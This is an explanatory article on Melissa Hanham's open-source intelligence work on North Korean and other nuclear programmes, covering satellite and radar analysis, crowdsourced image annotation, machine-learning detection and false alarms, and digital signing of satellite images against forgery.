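# Melissa Hanham on AI, open-source intelligence and nuclear verification

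## Who is Melissa Hanham, and how does she study nuclear programmes from open sources?

Melissa Hanham analyses nuclear and missile programmes, especially North Korea's. She uses open-source intelligence (OSINT), analysis based only on information that anyone may lawfully obtain, including satellite images bought from private companies. Much of her work relates to verification, which means checking whether a state is complying with an arms-control or nonproliferation agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the main verification system, called safeguards, which uses inspections and monitoring to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

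The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. It follows the country's programme through satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), so its evidence there is largely the kind Hanham uses. Verification can be hard even where a state co-operates. *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019), a paper on uranium mining that Hanham co-wrote, noted that the production figures some states report to the IAEA can be difficult to confirm.

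### Career

Hanham earned a master's degree at Columbia University and worked in China and South Korea for the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to prevent them, according to Middlebury, the Vermont college. She then joined the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California, part of Middlebury's graduate school, as a research associate and later became a senior research associate. Her author page, *Melissa Hanham*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk lists 18 posts between 2015 and 2017 and a course on open-source analysis that she taught in Monterey. In 2018 the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation concerned with nuclear weapons, awarded her its Paul Olum Grant. She received it partly for leading Geo4Nonpro, a website where experts annotate satellite images, according to *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018).

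She left CNS around the start of 2019. CNS published *Eyes on U* on 16 January, and by 9 March the press was quoting her as an expert from the One Earth Future Foundation (Open Nuclear Network, *Satellite images reveal activity at North Korean rocket facility*, 2019). At the foundation she was both deputy director of Open Nuclear Network (ONN), a programme for reducing nuclear risk, and director of Datayo, its open-data project (Open Nuclear Network, *Russia Says It Does Not Have to Share Data on Nuclear Blast*). ONN was to open its Vienna office on 10 March 2020 (Open Nuclear Network, *OEF Nuclear Programme Provides Perspective on Risk Reduction Methods*, 2020).

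She was still ONN's deputy director in October 2020, when Reuters quoted her on a new missile in a North Korean parade. Her current position is unclear. She has been an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, but was not on its list of people in April 2026. An undated Carnegie Endowment biography, *Melissa Hanham*, describes her as an expert on open-source intelligence but names no employer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *open-source intelligence* page lists four articles, none by her. Her published work is mostly at CNS, Arms Control Wonk and 38 North, a website on North Korea, and she did most of it with colleagues. Her closest collaborator was Jeffrey Lewis, who directed the East Asia programme at CNS.

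### From a parade photograph to two buildings

In April 2012 North Korea displayed six road-mobile missiles at a parade in Pyongyang, and a photograph of one, on the bed of a 16-wheel truck, appeared online. The analysts in Monterey did not recognise the missile and wanted to know its range, engine and fuel, and where North Korea kept it.

They began with the truck, which matched a picture of the WS51200 in a Chinese manufacturer's brochure. North Korea had bought six from China, ostensibly for forestry. The equipment on the truck bed was a transporter erector launcher, which carries a missile and raises it upright for firing. The missile was a KN-08, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

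Finding the garage took longer. The team had 14 seconds of propaganda film in which Kim Jong Il, the country's leader until 2011, toured a hall full of missiles. According to Hanham, this was the only known footage from inside a North Korean building for assembling and housing such launchers. The team used it to work out the number and arrangement of the windows and the design of the roof, and drew the hall as a 3D model in SketchUp. They could not model the hall as one building because the film-makers had shot in two, one with KN-08s and the other with older Nodong missiles.

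Modelling the building's interior helped the team work out its exterior, which is what a satellite photographs. Lewis told O'Brien in a PBS interview that the team used the windows to work out the inside of the building, then used the inside to work out the outside, and after that needed only a rough idea of where to look. He added that one hall had a large raised skylight, visible from above, so that a crew could lift a missile fully upright indoors. The team narrowed the search with defectors' accounts and crowdsourced maps, then went through Google Earth and purchased satellite images until it had two candidate sites. Middlebury's account presents the result as what the team believes, which is fair because the evidence is a match of shapes.

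Hanham said she made the effort because knowing the buildings could help detect similar equipment in future, and because the trucks illustrated China's difficulty in enforcing its good export-control laws. She also wanted to prove that free or cheap tools were enough to answer such a question.

Her colleagues in Monterey have used objects of known size in the same way. When North Korea released pictures of a crane lifting a missile, they looked up the crane's specifications and estimated the missile's weight. To measure a warhead photographed beside Kim Jong Un, a student first worked out the size of Kim's face from pictures of him with the basketball player Dennis Rodman, whose height is on record. North Korea appears to have responded to this kind of analysis. According to the Anchorage Daily News, which also described the warhead exercise, Dave Schmerler of CNS located an earlier warhead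 display by counting roof beams and measuring skylights. The photographers shot the next display, in September 2017, in a bare white room that had no such features.

Hanham said nobody could tell from such pictures whether the object was the bomb that North Korea tested or a mock-up: "We don't have X-ray vision." She also saw an ethical problem in publishing too much, because an outside analyst who announces a design error helps the designers fix it. She said of North Korea's engineers that "we don't want to help solve their problems for them."

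### Burn marks near Kusong

A satellite system's usefulness to an analyst depends on its spatial resolution (the width of ground that one pixel covers) and its revisit rate (how often it photographs the same place). Buyers have usually had to trade one against the other. 38 North's *Surface Disturbances at the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017) explained that the best commercial images of the North Korean site had pixels of 31 to 50 centimetres, fine enough to show very small changes in the ground, but that high-resolution satellites passed over only about once a month. The San Francisco company Planet instead used many small, cheap satellites. They photographed places far more often, but according to Quartz their pixels were three to five metres wide, and analysts would have liked about one metre.

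In October 2016, frequency mattered more. North Korea tested two missiles from an airfield near Kusong, in the north-west, and both tests failed. US intelligence analysts judged them to be medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States. But the missiles had hardly flown, and military radar identifies a missile by tracking its flight.

Lewis, Hanham, Schmerler and their colleague Catherine Dill looked at the ground instead. Planet had images from the days after each attempt that included near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red. Living leaves reflect this light much more strongly than scorched ones. The team coloured this band red, so that healthy vegetation around the airstrip showed up and the burned patches stood out as gaps. The first scar was large, and Lewis took it to mean that the missile "had failed spectacularly", in words quoted by the Middlebury Institute.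 The second was smaller, which suggested a better flight. With only monthly images, the analysts might have found a burn but could not have matched each scar to a date.

The team concluded from the size of the damage that the missiles were much larger than the official estimate implied. It estimated a 50% chance that North Korea had just tested part of an ICBM, and Lewis named the KN-08, the missile from the parade, as a possibility he could not confirm. Eight months later North Korea launched its first ICBM, which had the range to reach Alaska, and within weeks it launched another that could reach Denver and Chicago. The launches vindicated the team's warning that a long-range missile was close, made when officials and other analysts were still saying it was years away, but they did not show what had burned the grass at Kusong.

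The team used the method again in October 2017 to check an unconfirmed report that North Korea had tested a solid-fuel engine. They guessed that the engineers would return to the concrete block used the year before. Planet's near-infrared images of that spot, taken over several days, showed signs of heat and force running in one direction away from the stand.

### Radar images of Punggye-ri

North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test inside a mountain on 3 September 2017. Seismic stations measured the shock, which the international body that monitors for nuclear tests put at magnitude 6.07. The stations were much less good at showing exactly where the test had happened. The location matters for estimating the bomb's power, because the same shock implies a bigger bomb if the explosion was under more rock.

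Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) offered a way to find the place. A SAR satellite sends out radio waves and builds an image from their reflections, so it works at night and through cloud. When the satellite returns to the same point in its orbit, an analyst can lay the new image over the old one and look for movement. Airbus, which sells images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X, had a pair with one-metre resolution from 26 August and 6 September. Ten days after the test, Lewis published an analysis in *SAR Image of Punggye-ri*. Seven people signed the analysis, including Hanham and two Airbus specialists.

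The pair showed that the peak of Mount Mantap had sunk visibly and that more than 85 acres (about 34 hectares) of its south-west flank had shifted by several metres. Similar images from before and after the January 2016 test had shown no such disturbance. The pair inferred that the explosion took place in the tunnels under Mantap, where North Korea had carried out its previous four tests, even though workers were digging another tunnel complex to the west.

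With the place came a depth, since the rock above those tunnels is up to 900 metres thick. The authors used a published formula that relates magnitude (Mb), yield in kilotons (Y) and depth in metres (H):

Mb = 1.0125 log Y − 0.7875 log H + 5.887

A magnitude of 6.07 gives a yield of about 300 kilotons at a depth of 900 metres and roughly 175 kilotons at half that depth. The authors warned that the site was poorly calibrated and that the estimate was sensitive to the assumed depth, so their figure of 300 kilotons or more is best read as the possible yield if the bomb lay under the full height of the mountain.

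They also could not say exactly how far the ground had dropped, because TerraSAR-X's 3.1-centimetre waves are too short to get through foliage and Mantap is wooded. The original analysis described the flank as "displaced", which allows for movement in any direction, but a year later Hanham and colleagues wrote that the 85 acres had "dropped several meters". A later satellite radar study, *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, supports the first wording. It found up to 3.5 metres of horizontal movement and only half a metre of subsidence, so the mountainside had mostly spread outwards.

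In May 2018 North Korea invited journalists to watch it blow up the tunnels and some of the buildings at Punggye-ri. The reporters could not go inside, so they could not tell how deep the charges lay. CNS and Airbus compared radar images from before and after the explosions, using a technique called change detection. One colour marked reflections that had vanished, another marked those that had appeared, and a third marked the ground that had changed most. The explosions at the tunnel entrances were much clearer in the radar comparison than in ordinary photographs, but trees again kept the radar from measuring anything deeper in. This mattered for verification because a blocked entrance is easier to reopen than a collapsed tunnel.

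### The suspected enrichment plant at Kangson

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share, usually in rows of fast-spinning centrifuges. For years the only North Korean enrichment plant that outsiders could identify was at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In May 2018 the Washington Post, drawing on work by David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, reported a secret second plant at a place "believed to be called Kangsong".

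The name Kangsong did not help much at first. It is a common place name in North Korea, and Grace Liu of CNS recalled that none of the Kangsongs on the centre's paper map fitted. At the end of June, press reports gave the name that US intelligence used, Kangson, which was the colonial-era Japanese name for Chollima, a steel town near Pyongyang. Lewis searched the area and ruled out one large site after another. According to The Diplomat (2018), which published the find in July, state media had shown Kim Jong Il or Kim Jong Un visiting every big plant in the district except one.

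The team bought high-resolution images of that plant. A wall about a kilometre long ran round a hall of 50 by 110 metres, and the apartment blocks beside it were unusually good for the district. The site also had a monument of the kind North Korea puts up after a leader's visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the hall's roof was bare while the roofs around it had snow on them, a sign of steady heat inside. Google Earth images showed farmland there in 2001 and a nearly finished plant in 2009, and the team obtained an image from April 2002 that showed the hall under construction. A US government source then told The Diplomat that this was the site American intelligence called Kangson.

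The credit for the find belongs to Lewis and the team he led, as Schmerler told Gudbergsdottir, who wrote the institute's own account. That account mentions Hanham as the originator of Geo4Nonpro, where the images went online. Lewis also described the site more cautiously than some publications did. The Diplomat's article called it North Korea's first covert enrichment facility, and the CNS paper that Hanham co-wrote that autumn listed "Kangson uranium-enrichment facility" as the project's most impressive discovery. Lewis told The Diplomat that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". He said only that the building was suitable and that nothing about it was obviously inconsistent with the idea.

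Within weeks, 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) objected that the article offered little tangible evidence of enrichment. Albright, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security (2018), said he had chosen to describe governments' disagreements about the site without revealing, or even knowing, exactly where it was. The most serious challenge was 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), which examined images going back to the early 2000s and found that the site seemed to lack the supporting infrastructure that enrichment plants normally have, in North Korea and elsewhere. It looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts, and a warm roof and a guarded wall fit that reading equally well. In a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*, Albright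 said that anomalies still kept him from high confidence, and a source familiar with US intelligence said there were reasons to believe in enrichment there but no conclusive evidence.

The next evidence came from North Korea itself, whose state media published photographs in September 2024 of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. The CNS open-source team and the news service NK Pro compared the photographs with satellite images and judged that the hall was probably at Kangson, where builders had added floor space earlier that year (NK Pro, *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, 2024). Daily NK agreed, but noted that some analysts still placed the visit at Yongbyon or elsewhere. In 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke to the agency's board about undeclared enrichment facilities at both Kangson and Yongbyon. His statement was much firmer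 than anything Lewis was willing to say in 2018, although it still rests on evidence gathered from outside the country.

The newest expansion is at Yongbyon. On 18 November 2026 Grossi told the board that North Korea had extended the older enrichment plant there. Construction began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October. Zwirko (2026) pointed out in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that NK Pro had already reported the work in September.

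## What can crowds and machine learning do with satellite images of nuclear sites?

Hanham's first attempt to get more out of satellite images relied on people. In 2016 there was plenty of hype about commercial imagery and crowdsourcing as aids to verification, and Hanham (2016) announced on Arms Control Wonk, in *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!*, that she had decided to combine them. She built the Geo4Nonpro website with Lewis and Dill, and CNS launched it that April.

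### Geo4Nonpro

The plan was to open a "campaign" every month, each with fresh images of a suspected weapons site. Some campaigns included images from several dates or images taken in light the eye cannot see. Members clicked on an image to drop a pin and wrote a note about what they thought was there. Hanham wanted a "curated" crowd, and she asked for rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as the usual policy specialists. Anyone could apply, and the public could watch. A team inside CNS analysed the same sites separately, because Hanham wanted to know whether the crowd would beat the in-house experts.

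CNS invited 526 experts, and 237 people joined in the first year, 45% of the target. The site was cheap to run but had a clumsy log-in and unpredictable outages. Hanham said in NV5 Geospatial's *Remote Sensing Sleuths Suss Out WMDs* that it had proved the concept but was hard to use, so the team looked for professional engineers. Harris Geospatial rebuilt it, and CNS relaunched it on 16 June 2018. Staff vetted each new account by hand because they judged that an automatic bot test would be less thorough.

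That October, Hanham and colleagues reported that the sample was still too small for machine-learning programs to automate the analysis. They described what users had pinned in each campaign, but gave no score comparing the crowd with the in-house team.

The best result came from Shahrud, a missile-testing site in Iran. The team had posted images from 19 and 27 June 2017 that seemed to show a test stand before and after the firing of a solid-fuel engine. A newcomer soon marked the fresh scorching with one of their first pins. The team attributed this speed to the small area the images covered, which was little more than the crater containing the test stands. The newcomer identified the scorching correctly, but CNS had already done most of the search by choosing the site, the dates and the spot.

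The crowd did much less elsewhere. Images of Homs, a Syrian site that Western forces had bombed, drew a single pin. Barzah, bombed in the same raid, drew nearly 30, all from one user who claimed to be a third-year student at an American high school. Near-infrared images of an engine-testing site at Hamhung in North Korea drew a handful of pins, even though the campaign coincided with a big news story. No independent expert had annotated the radar image of Punggye-ri, so Hanham added a few pins herself to help people read it. Missile sites such as Korla in China did better, probably because a launch pad is large and easy to recognise. Kangson drew the most traffic.

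Users labelled famous places and obvious objects but mostly left unlabelled the kinds of image that people find hard to read. Their labels are a poor basis for training software, because software would be most useful on those harder images.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) closed the project in 2020. Its *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020) mentions that staff investigated machine-learning uses for the pins between 2018 and 2020, but reports no results. The most likely explanation is the shortage of data that the team had described in 2018. Hanham had left CNS about halfway through that period.

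### Training software to find a launcher

Object detection means using software to find a particular kind of object, such as a missile launcher, in an image. Developers usually train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. First, people draw a box around every launcher in a collection of images and label it. The network predicts where the launchers are, and the training program measures how far the predictions are from the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the network on labelled images it wasn't trained on. In use, the network gives each patch of ground a score, and the operator sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. Lowering that minimum finds more launchers but also causes more false alarms from objects such as lorries.

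Machine learning on satellite images takes a great many labels. One public training set, xView, contains a million labelled objects in 60 classes, an average of nearly 17,000 per class, on images with 30-centimetre pixels. Its makers used a crowd to draw the boxes and accepted that this would introduce some errors, according to DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) Satellite*. There can be far fewer examples of a missile to label. North Korea, for instance, showed only six KN-08s at its 2012 parade.

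Howe, Reite and colleagues point out in *Generating Synthetic Data for Remote Sensing* that having many labelled images is not enough. The images must also be specific to the task and cover the full variety of what the network will encounter. For a launcher, that would include snow, low sun, netting and a vehicle halfway out of a tunnel. A network trained only on images of launchers on parade may learn to recognise the parade instead of the launcher. Howe and colleagues propose adding computer-generated images, which help only as far as the people making them know what the real objects look like.

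### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Even a well-trained detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Hanham's, suppose an analyst cuts a country's satellite images into 1,000,000 tiles, 10 of which contain a launcher. The detector spots 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of empty tiles.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
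- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is right. In general, if a fraction p of tiles contains a target, the detector catches a fraction d of the targets, and it flags a fraction f of the empty tiles, then

share of alerts that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would find only 0.1 more launchers on average. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand for even half the alerts to be correct. Running the detector again on the next day's images would not help much if the same water tank looked like a launcher on both days.

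The detector is still worth having, provided that a person checks every alert before anyone treats it as a finding. At five seconds per tile, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to look at all million tiles, but about 14 hours to look at the 10,010 flagged ones. That saves 99% of the labour while missing almost nothing.

Researchers at the University of Missouri's Center for Geospatial Intelligence found a similar saving when they used a neural network to look for surface-to-air missile sites across nearly 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. According to beSpacific's *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China*, people with no experience of imagery analysis reviewed the network's most confident hits, and the time they needed fell from 60 hours to 42 minutes. Together, they and the network matched the 90% accuracy of expert analysts. Fixed missile sites are favourable targets,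 though, because they don't move and tend to have a recognisable layout. SpaceNews reported that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had asked companies for tools of this kind so that skilled analysts could spend their time on harder problems.

### Looking for change instead

An analyst with too few examples of a target can use change detection, as CNS and Airbus did with the radar images of Punggye-ri. This method does not require thousands of labelled images of launchers, but the analyst has to decide which changes matter.

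*Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, in Trajectory Magazine, describes how CNS staff looked for changes at Dawadmi, a suspected missile base in Saudi Arabia that they had been checking only every few years. They ran a commercial change-detection program on two free images with 30-metre pixels, from April 2013 and November 2014, but it flagged only differences in the shadows. They then used another program to sort the pixels into 30 groups by reflected light. One group contained most of the buildings and some of the disturbed earth, and it had grown substantially between the two dates. Sharper images confirmed that the site had expanded.

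CNS had not noticed the expansion until 2018, when it concluded that the site was a Chinese-supplied missile factory. US officials said in late 2019 that the intelligence community had reached the same conclusion. CNS staff argued that an automated version of the method could have alerted them several years earlier. That may be so, but they already knew about the expansion when they picked out the useful group of pixels, and they did not report how many false alarms the method would produce across a whole region. The article also promotes the software they used.

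In North Korea, CNS tried combining software with human judgement to find hidden missile sites. Its analysts had noticed that missile sites there often lie at the ends of new mountain roads, according to OmniSci, a data-analysis company that worked on the trial. Planet used machine learning to extract roads, which are common and easy to label, and supplied a monthly map of road changes. CNS combined this map with data on elevation, slope and position in the landscape. OmniSci's *Finding Purposefully Hidden Sites with GPUs and ML* explains that, because fewer than 20 sites were known, CNS had analysts work out the features of those sites semi-manually and then search for similar places.

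### What Hanham claimed in 2020

Hanham set out her view of machine learning in a short essay for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She alone wrote the essay, which is the second of four in *Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance* (Borrett, Hanham and colleagues, 2020). She argued that object detection and change detection were becoming more common because more satellites, with more kinds of sensor, now covered every part of the Earth. In 2018 Planet became the first organisation to photograph the Earth's whole surface every day, which she said even governments could not match. Universities and companies were also developing the tools, so governments had no monopoly on them.

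Her main example was Skylight, a ship-monitoring product from the company Vulcan. Ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position, but a crew with something to hide can switch it off. Skylight combined ordinary and radar images with position data and a database of vessels, and could identify ships that were not transmitting. It could also detect suspicious behaviour, such as two ships meeting to transfer cargo, and was beginning to forecast where vessels would go. Ships suit machine learning because there are many of them to learn from, they stand out against water, and honest crews broadcast their identity and position, which gives developers a steady supply of labels. Missile launchers offer none of these advantages, so success with ships is weak evidence that the same methods would work on launchers.

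Hanham expected that further use of machine learning would improve the analysis of satellite data, but wrote that human expertise would "nonetheless remain essential". She therefore concluded that states should pay to train analysts in a wider range of countries and subsidise images for treaty verification, since the technology was mostly benefiting countries with strong universities and industry.

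She had helped to make a similar argument the year before. In *Eyes on U*, Liu and colleagues presented machine learning as a way to screen images from around the world and direct analysts to the most active uranium mines and mills. They preferred software that classifies groups of pixels to software that classifies each pixel separately, because several studies had found it likely to detect change more accurately. They had also hoped to build a library of the patterns of light that uranium mines reflect across hundreds of narrow colour bands, so that software could search images for those patterns. But the only data available had 30-metre pixels, and at that scale the ore contained too little uranium to show up. They are not quite consistent about this, since they later write that the same data had "shown promise" for building the library.

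In the 2020 essay, Hanham wrote that commercial satellites were "certainly no replacement" for IAEA safeguards inspections, or even for the aerial photography that states allowed one another under the Open Skies Treaty. She thought satellite data would make inspectors more productive. The uranium study shows one reason for her caution. Copper and uranium mills use much of the same equipment. An image can sometimes rule uranium out, for example by showing a large plant for purifying copper with electricity. It is much harder to confirm from an image that a mill processes uranium, whereas an inspector can take a sample.

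Inspectors have also missed nuclear activities. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's information division, recalled in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018) that Iraq had run undeclared activities for about a decade alongside the declared ones that the agency was checking. After the discovery in 1991, inspectors used pictures from U-2 spy planes to prepare for their first visit to a site. Hanham had the same division of labour in mind, in which overhead images are used to identify places to visit and people then establish what is there.

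### Has the software caught up?

The number of satellite images has kept growing. By 2024 commercial high-resolution satellites were photographing millions of square kilometres a day, while a human analyst could review about 100 square kilometres, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Software had long been able to identify simple objects such as ships, aircraft and railway wagons. But the Stanford researchers said there was still no automatic way to establish whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the signs were subtle, varied between facilities and were often deliberately obscured. In their experiment, analysts and students studied heat images alongside ordinary ones and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.

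That assessment dates from April 2024, and developers have had more than two years to improve the software since then. The number of known weapons sites to train it on has not grown nearly as fast. One way to address this shortage is to take a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of data, and fine-tune it with fewer labels. In a 2026 working paper from the Free University of Berlin, Kihun Kim chose North Korea as a hard test of this approach because verified labels for it are scarce, and used substitute labels to train the model to classify land cover. Land-cover maps could make change detection more reliable in places that outsiders cannot visit, but recognising a camouflaged launcher requires much finer distinctions.

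*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines how a state could mislead AI analysis of satellite images, which Hanham's essay did not discuss. The article cites research including Adhikari and colleagues (2020) on hiding objects from aerial detectors with specially designed patches, and Du and colleagues (2022) on physical attacks against an aerial detector. A network's score depends on patterns in the pixels, so an attacker who can experiment with a similar network can find the pattern that lowers the score most and paint it on the target. The network might then fail to detect a launcher that a person would still recognize despite its odd markings.

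Brewer and colleagues (2022), whom He also cites, studied backdoors in networks trained on satellite images. In a typical backdoor attack, somebody adds doctored examples to the training set, and the network then behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in an image. A website that collects labels from volunteers would be an obvious place to add them, which is a good argument for Geo4Nonpro's hand-checked accounts.

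Such attacks support Hanham's view that people remain necessary, but they also expose a weakness in using software as a screen. A person who reviews only the alerts can throw out false ones and will never see the launcher that the network missed. Checking some unflagged tiles at random would hardly help. In the illustrative country above, a random sample of 10,000 tiles would contain, on average, a tenth of a launcher. A better safeguard is to use a second kind of sensor, since paint that fools a network trained on photographs need not change a radar echo. (Faked images are a separate problem, because there the picture itself is false.)

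### A treaty without on-site inspectors

The strongest challenge to Hanham's position on inspectors comes from the Federation of American Scientists. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ran until February 2026 with no option to renew it. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and opposed intrusive inspections. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed that the two countries keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data, and check each other by satellite. Each side would help the other to see its forces, an arrangement Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means". For example, a country might open a silo door at a time the other side had chosen, as a satellite passed over.

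Under the plan, radar satellites would monitor air bases in all weathers, and a machine-learning algorithm would detect, classify and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrated the first step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo air base in Russia, in which software had detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters. At warhead stores, algorithms would compare successive radar images and alert analysts to unexpected traffic. The host country could make the traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them.

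Cooperation would make false alarms a smaller share of all alerts, because a treaty would identify where to look. If the same illustrative detector, with 99% detection and 1% false alarms, scanned a declared base where 50 of 200 aircraft are nuclear bombers, it would give about 50 correct alerts and one or two false ones. The painted codes would settle most of the doubtful cases. The proposal would also keep the old rule that neither side may interfere with the other's satellites, and a patch designed to blind the algorithm would presumably break that rule.

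Morić and Korda acknowledge that satellite monitoring would miss some things. Images could show how many cones are on top of a missile but not which are nuclear warheads and which are decoys, so the count would be an upper limit on the number of warheads. Moving a few weapons in secret might well go unnoticed, although a large build-up would be hard to hide. Commercial images are still barely good enough for some of the tasks. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the bumps in the tubes could be missiles or protective water seals.

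They claim at one point that, with full cooperation, satellites could provide "the same degree of mutual transparency" as New START's verification. Elsewhere they say confidence would start lower and approach that level over time, which fits their examples better. As evidence that remote monitoring can work, they cite a January 2025 US government assessment, which found with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although inspections had stopped years earlier. But the government has spy satellites and other secret sources, so its confidence does not show what analysts could do with commercial images.

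The proposal also deals with a different job from the one Hanham was discussing. Bombers and silos are large, stand in the open, and in this plan belong to governments that have agreed to display them. IAEA inspectors have to account for nuclear material inside buildings and look for activities that a state has not declared. Even Morić and Korda would first send inspectors to certain storage sites to confirm that they held no warheads, and would rely on satellites only after that.

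## Could faked satellite images undermine arms-control verification?

Hanham's group was exposing faked pictures before generative AI made them easy to produce. North Korean state television showed Kim Jong Un on a boat, watching a missile rise from the sea into the clouds. The film showed the launch from several angles, as if it had succeeded. Hanham and her colleagues at CNS concluded that the footage was a composite and that the missile had blown up.

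Middlebury Magazine's *True Detectives* (2018) describes how the team worked it out. Schmerler found the approximate location by matching the mountains in the film to Google Earth. He also remembered the shot of the missile entering the clouds from a 2014 test of a different missile, a Scud. The editors had altered the speeds of the three launch shots, so Dill corrected them and played the shots side by side. He found that one was a cropped mirror image of another. Hanham noticed that the longest clip ended with flames engulfing the missile and pieces flying off. To check that this was abnormal, the team compared the clip with an old Soviet film of a similar missile, which showed vapour but no explosion.

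The team caught the editors because they had reused old Scud footage and, as Hanham put it, left in too many frames. An editor with a modern video generator would not need that footage.

Governments have altered satellite images too. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry presented images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers within range of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on the day a missile destroyed it. Puccioni and Ashdown recount in *Raising standards* that the investigative group Bellingcat found that the images had been taken before that day and that the ministry had digitally modified them. Proof that an image is authentic therefore has to cover its date as well as its contents.

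### The case for signing images

Hanham appears to have made no public statement about deepfaked satellite images, which are made or altered with generative AI and presented as real. Her published arguments are about how to authenticate genuine images. She first made them with four colleagues in a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

In *Emerging Satellites for Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Verification* (2016), Patton, Lewis and colleagues wrote that anyone using an image to check compliance with a treaty needs to know that the satellite took it at the stated time and place, and that nobody altered it before it reached the analyst. They called for a chain of custody, a record that lets an analyst trace an image from the sensor through every processing step.

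The chain would start with a time stamp and a digital signature on the raw data. Ideally, the company would sign the data at the sensor, aboard the satellite, because signing at the ground station would leave more room for doubt about what had happened to the data beforehand.

The company would then document how it turned the raw data into a usable picture, and share its calibration files and descriptions of its algorithms. A treaty organisation would not have to retrace these steps for every image, but could if a state disputed one. The record would also expose honest mistakes, such as using software to bring out detail too faint for the sensor to register, which produces only processed noise.

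Finally, companies would publish the technical standards they used. One international standard, ISO 19130, covers the sensor models that software uses to place an image on a map. A company that followed it could cite the standard instead of revealing its own methods. Patton and colleagues would accept any standard that was public and well defined.

Hanham repeated the demand under her own name in her 2020 essay for Borrett and colleagues, quoting the 2016 report on retracing every step. She wanted providers to document the chain of custody carefully and protect it from tampering, and thought they might also have to share calibration details and processing methods. The essay is less specific than the report, since she does not mention signatures or say that protection should begin at the sensor.

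### How a signature exposes one altered pixel

The satellite company Satellogic has digitally signed every delivery since 8 September 2025. Its *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables* describes the procedure, which uses a hash function to turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The function, SHA-256, produces a hash of 256 ones and zeros. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel flips about half of the digits.

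1. Satellogic calculates the hash of every file in the order and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds.
3. The customer downloads the matching public key, which is open to anyone, and uses it to check that the signature fits the manifest.
4. The customer recalculates the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

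Suppose somebody intercepts an image and raises the brightness of one pixel from 112 to 113. Nobody would see the difference, but the file's hash would no longer match the one in the manifest. The forger could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature. To make a new signature, the forger would need the private key.

Satellogic's signatures use RSA. A version with numbers small enough to check by hand shows why the private key matters. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the manifest's hash is 4. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

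- The company signs: 4⁷ mod 33 = 16
- The customer checks: 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash

If the altered pixel changes the manifest's hash to 9, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. To pass, the forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. There are only 33 candidates, so the forger can soon find 15 by trial and error. Satellogic replaces 33 with a number of more than 1,200 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to forge a signature at that size without the private key.

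Legitimate edits, such as cropping an image or saving it in another format, change the hash just as tampering does. A signature on the raw data is therefore of limited use unless the analyst also has the processing record that Patton and colleagues asked for, ideally with a new signature at every step.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact files, but not that the objects in the picture are real. If a state parks a wooden launcher beside a road, the satellite will photograph it accurately and the signature will be valid. The signature would also be valid for an image of a real launcher painted to fool detection software.

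A company could also alter an image before signing it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a Dutch company once sold the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. A signature added after the doctoring would have passed every check. Signing at the sensor would make this much harder, because a customer could ask for the signed raw data and repeat the processing.

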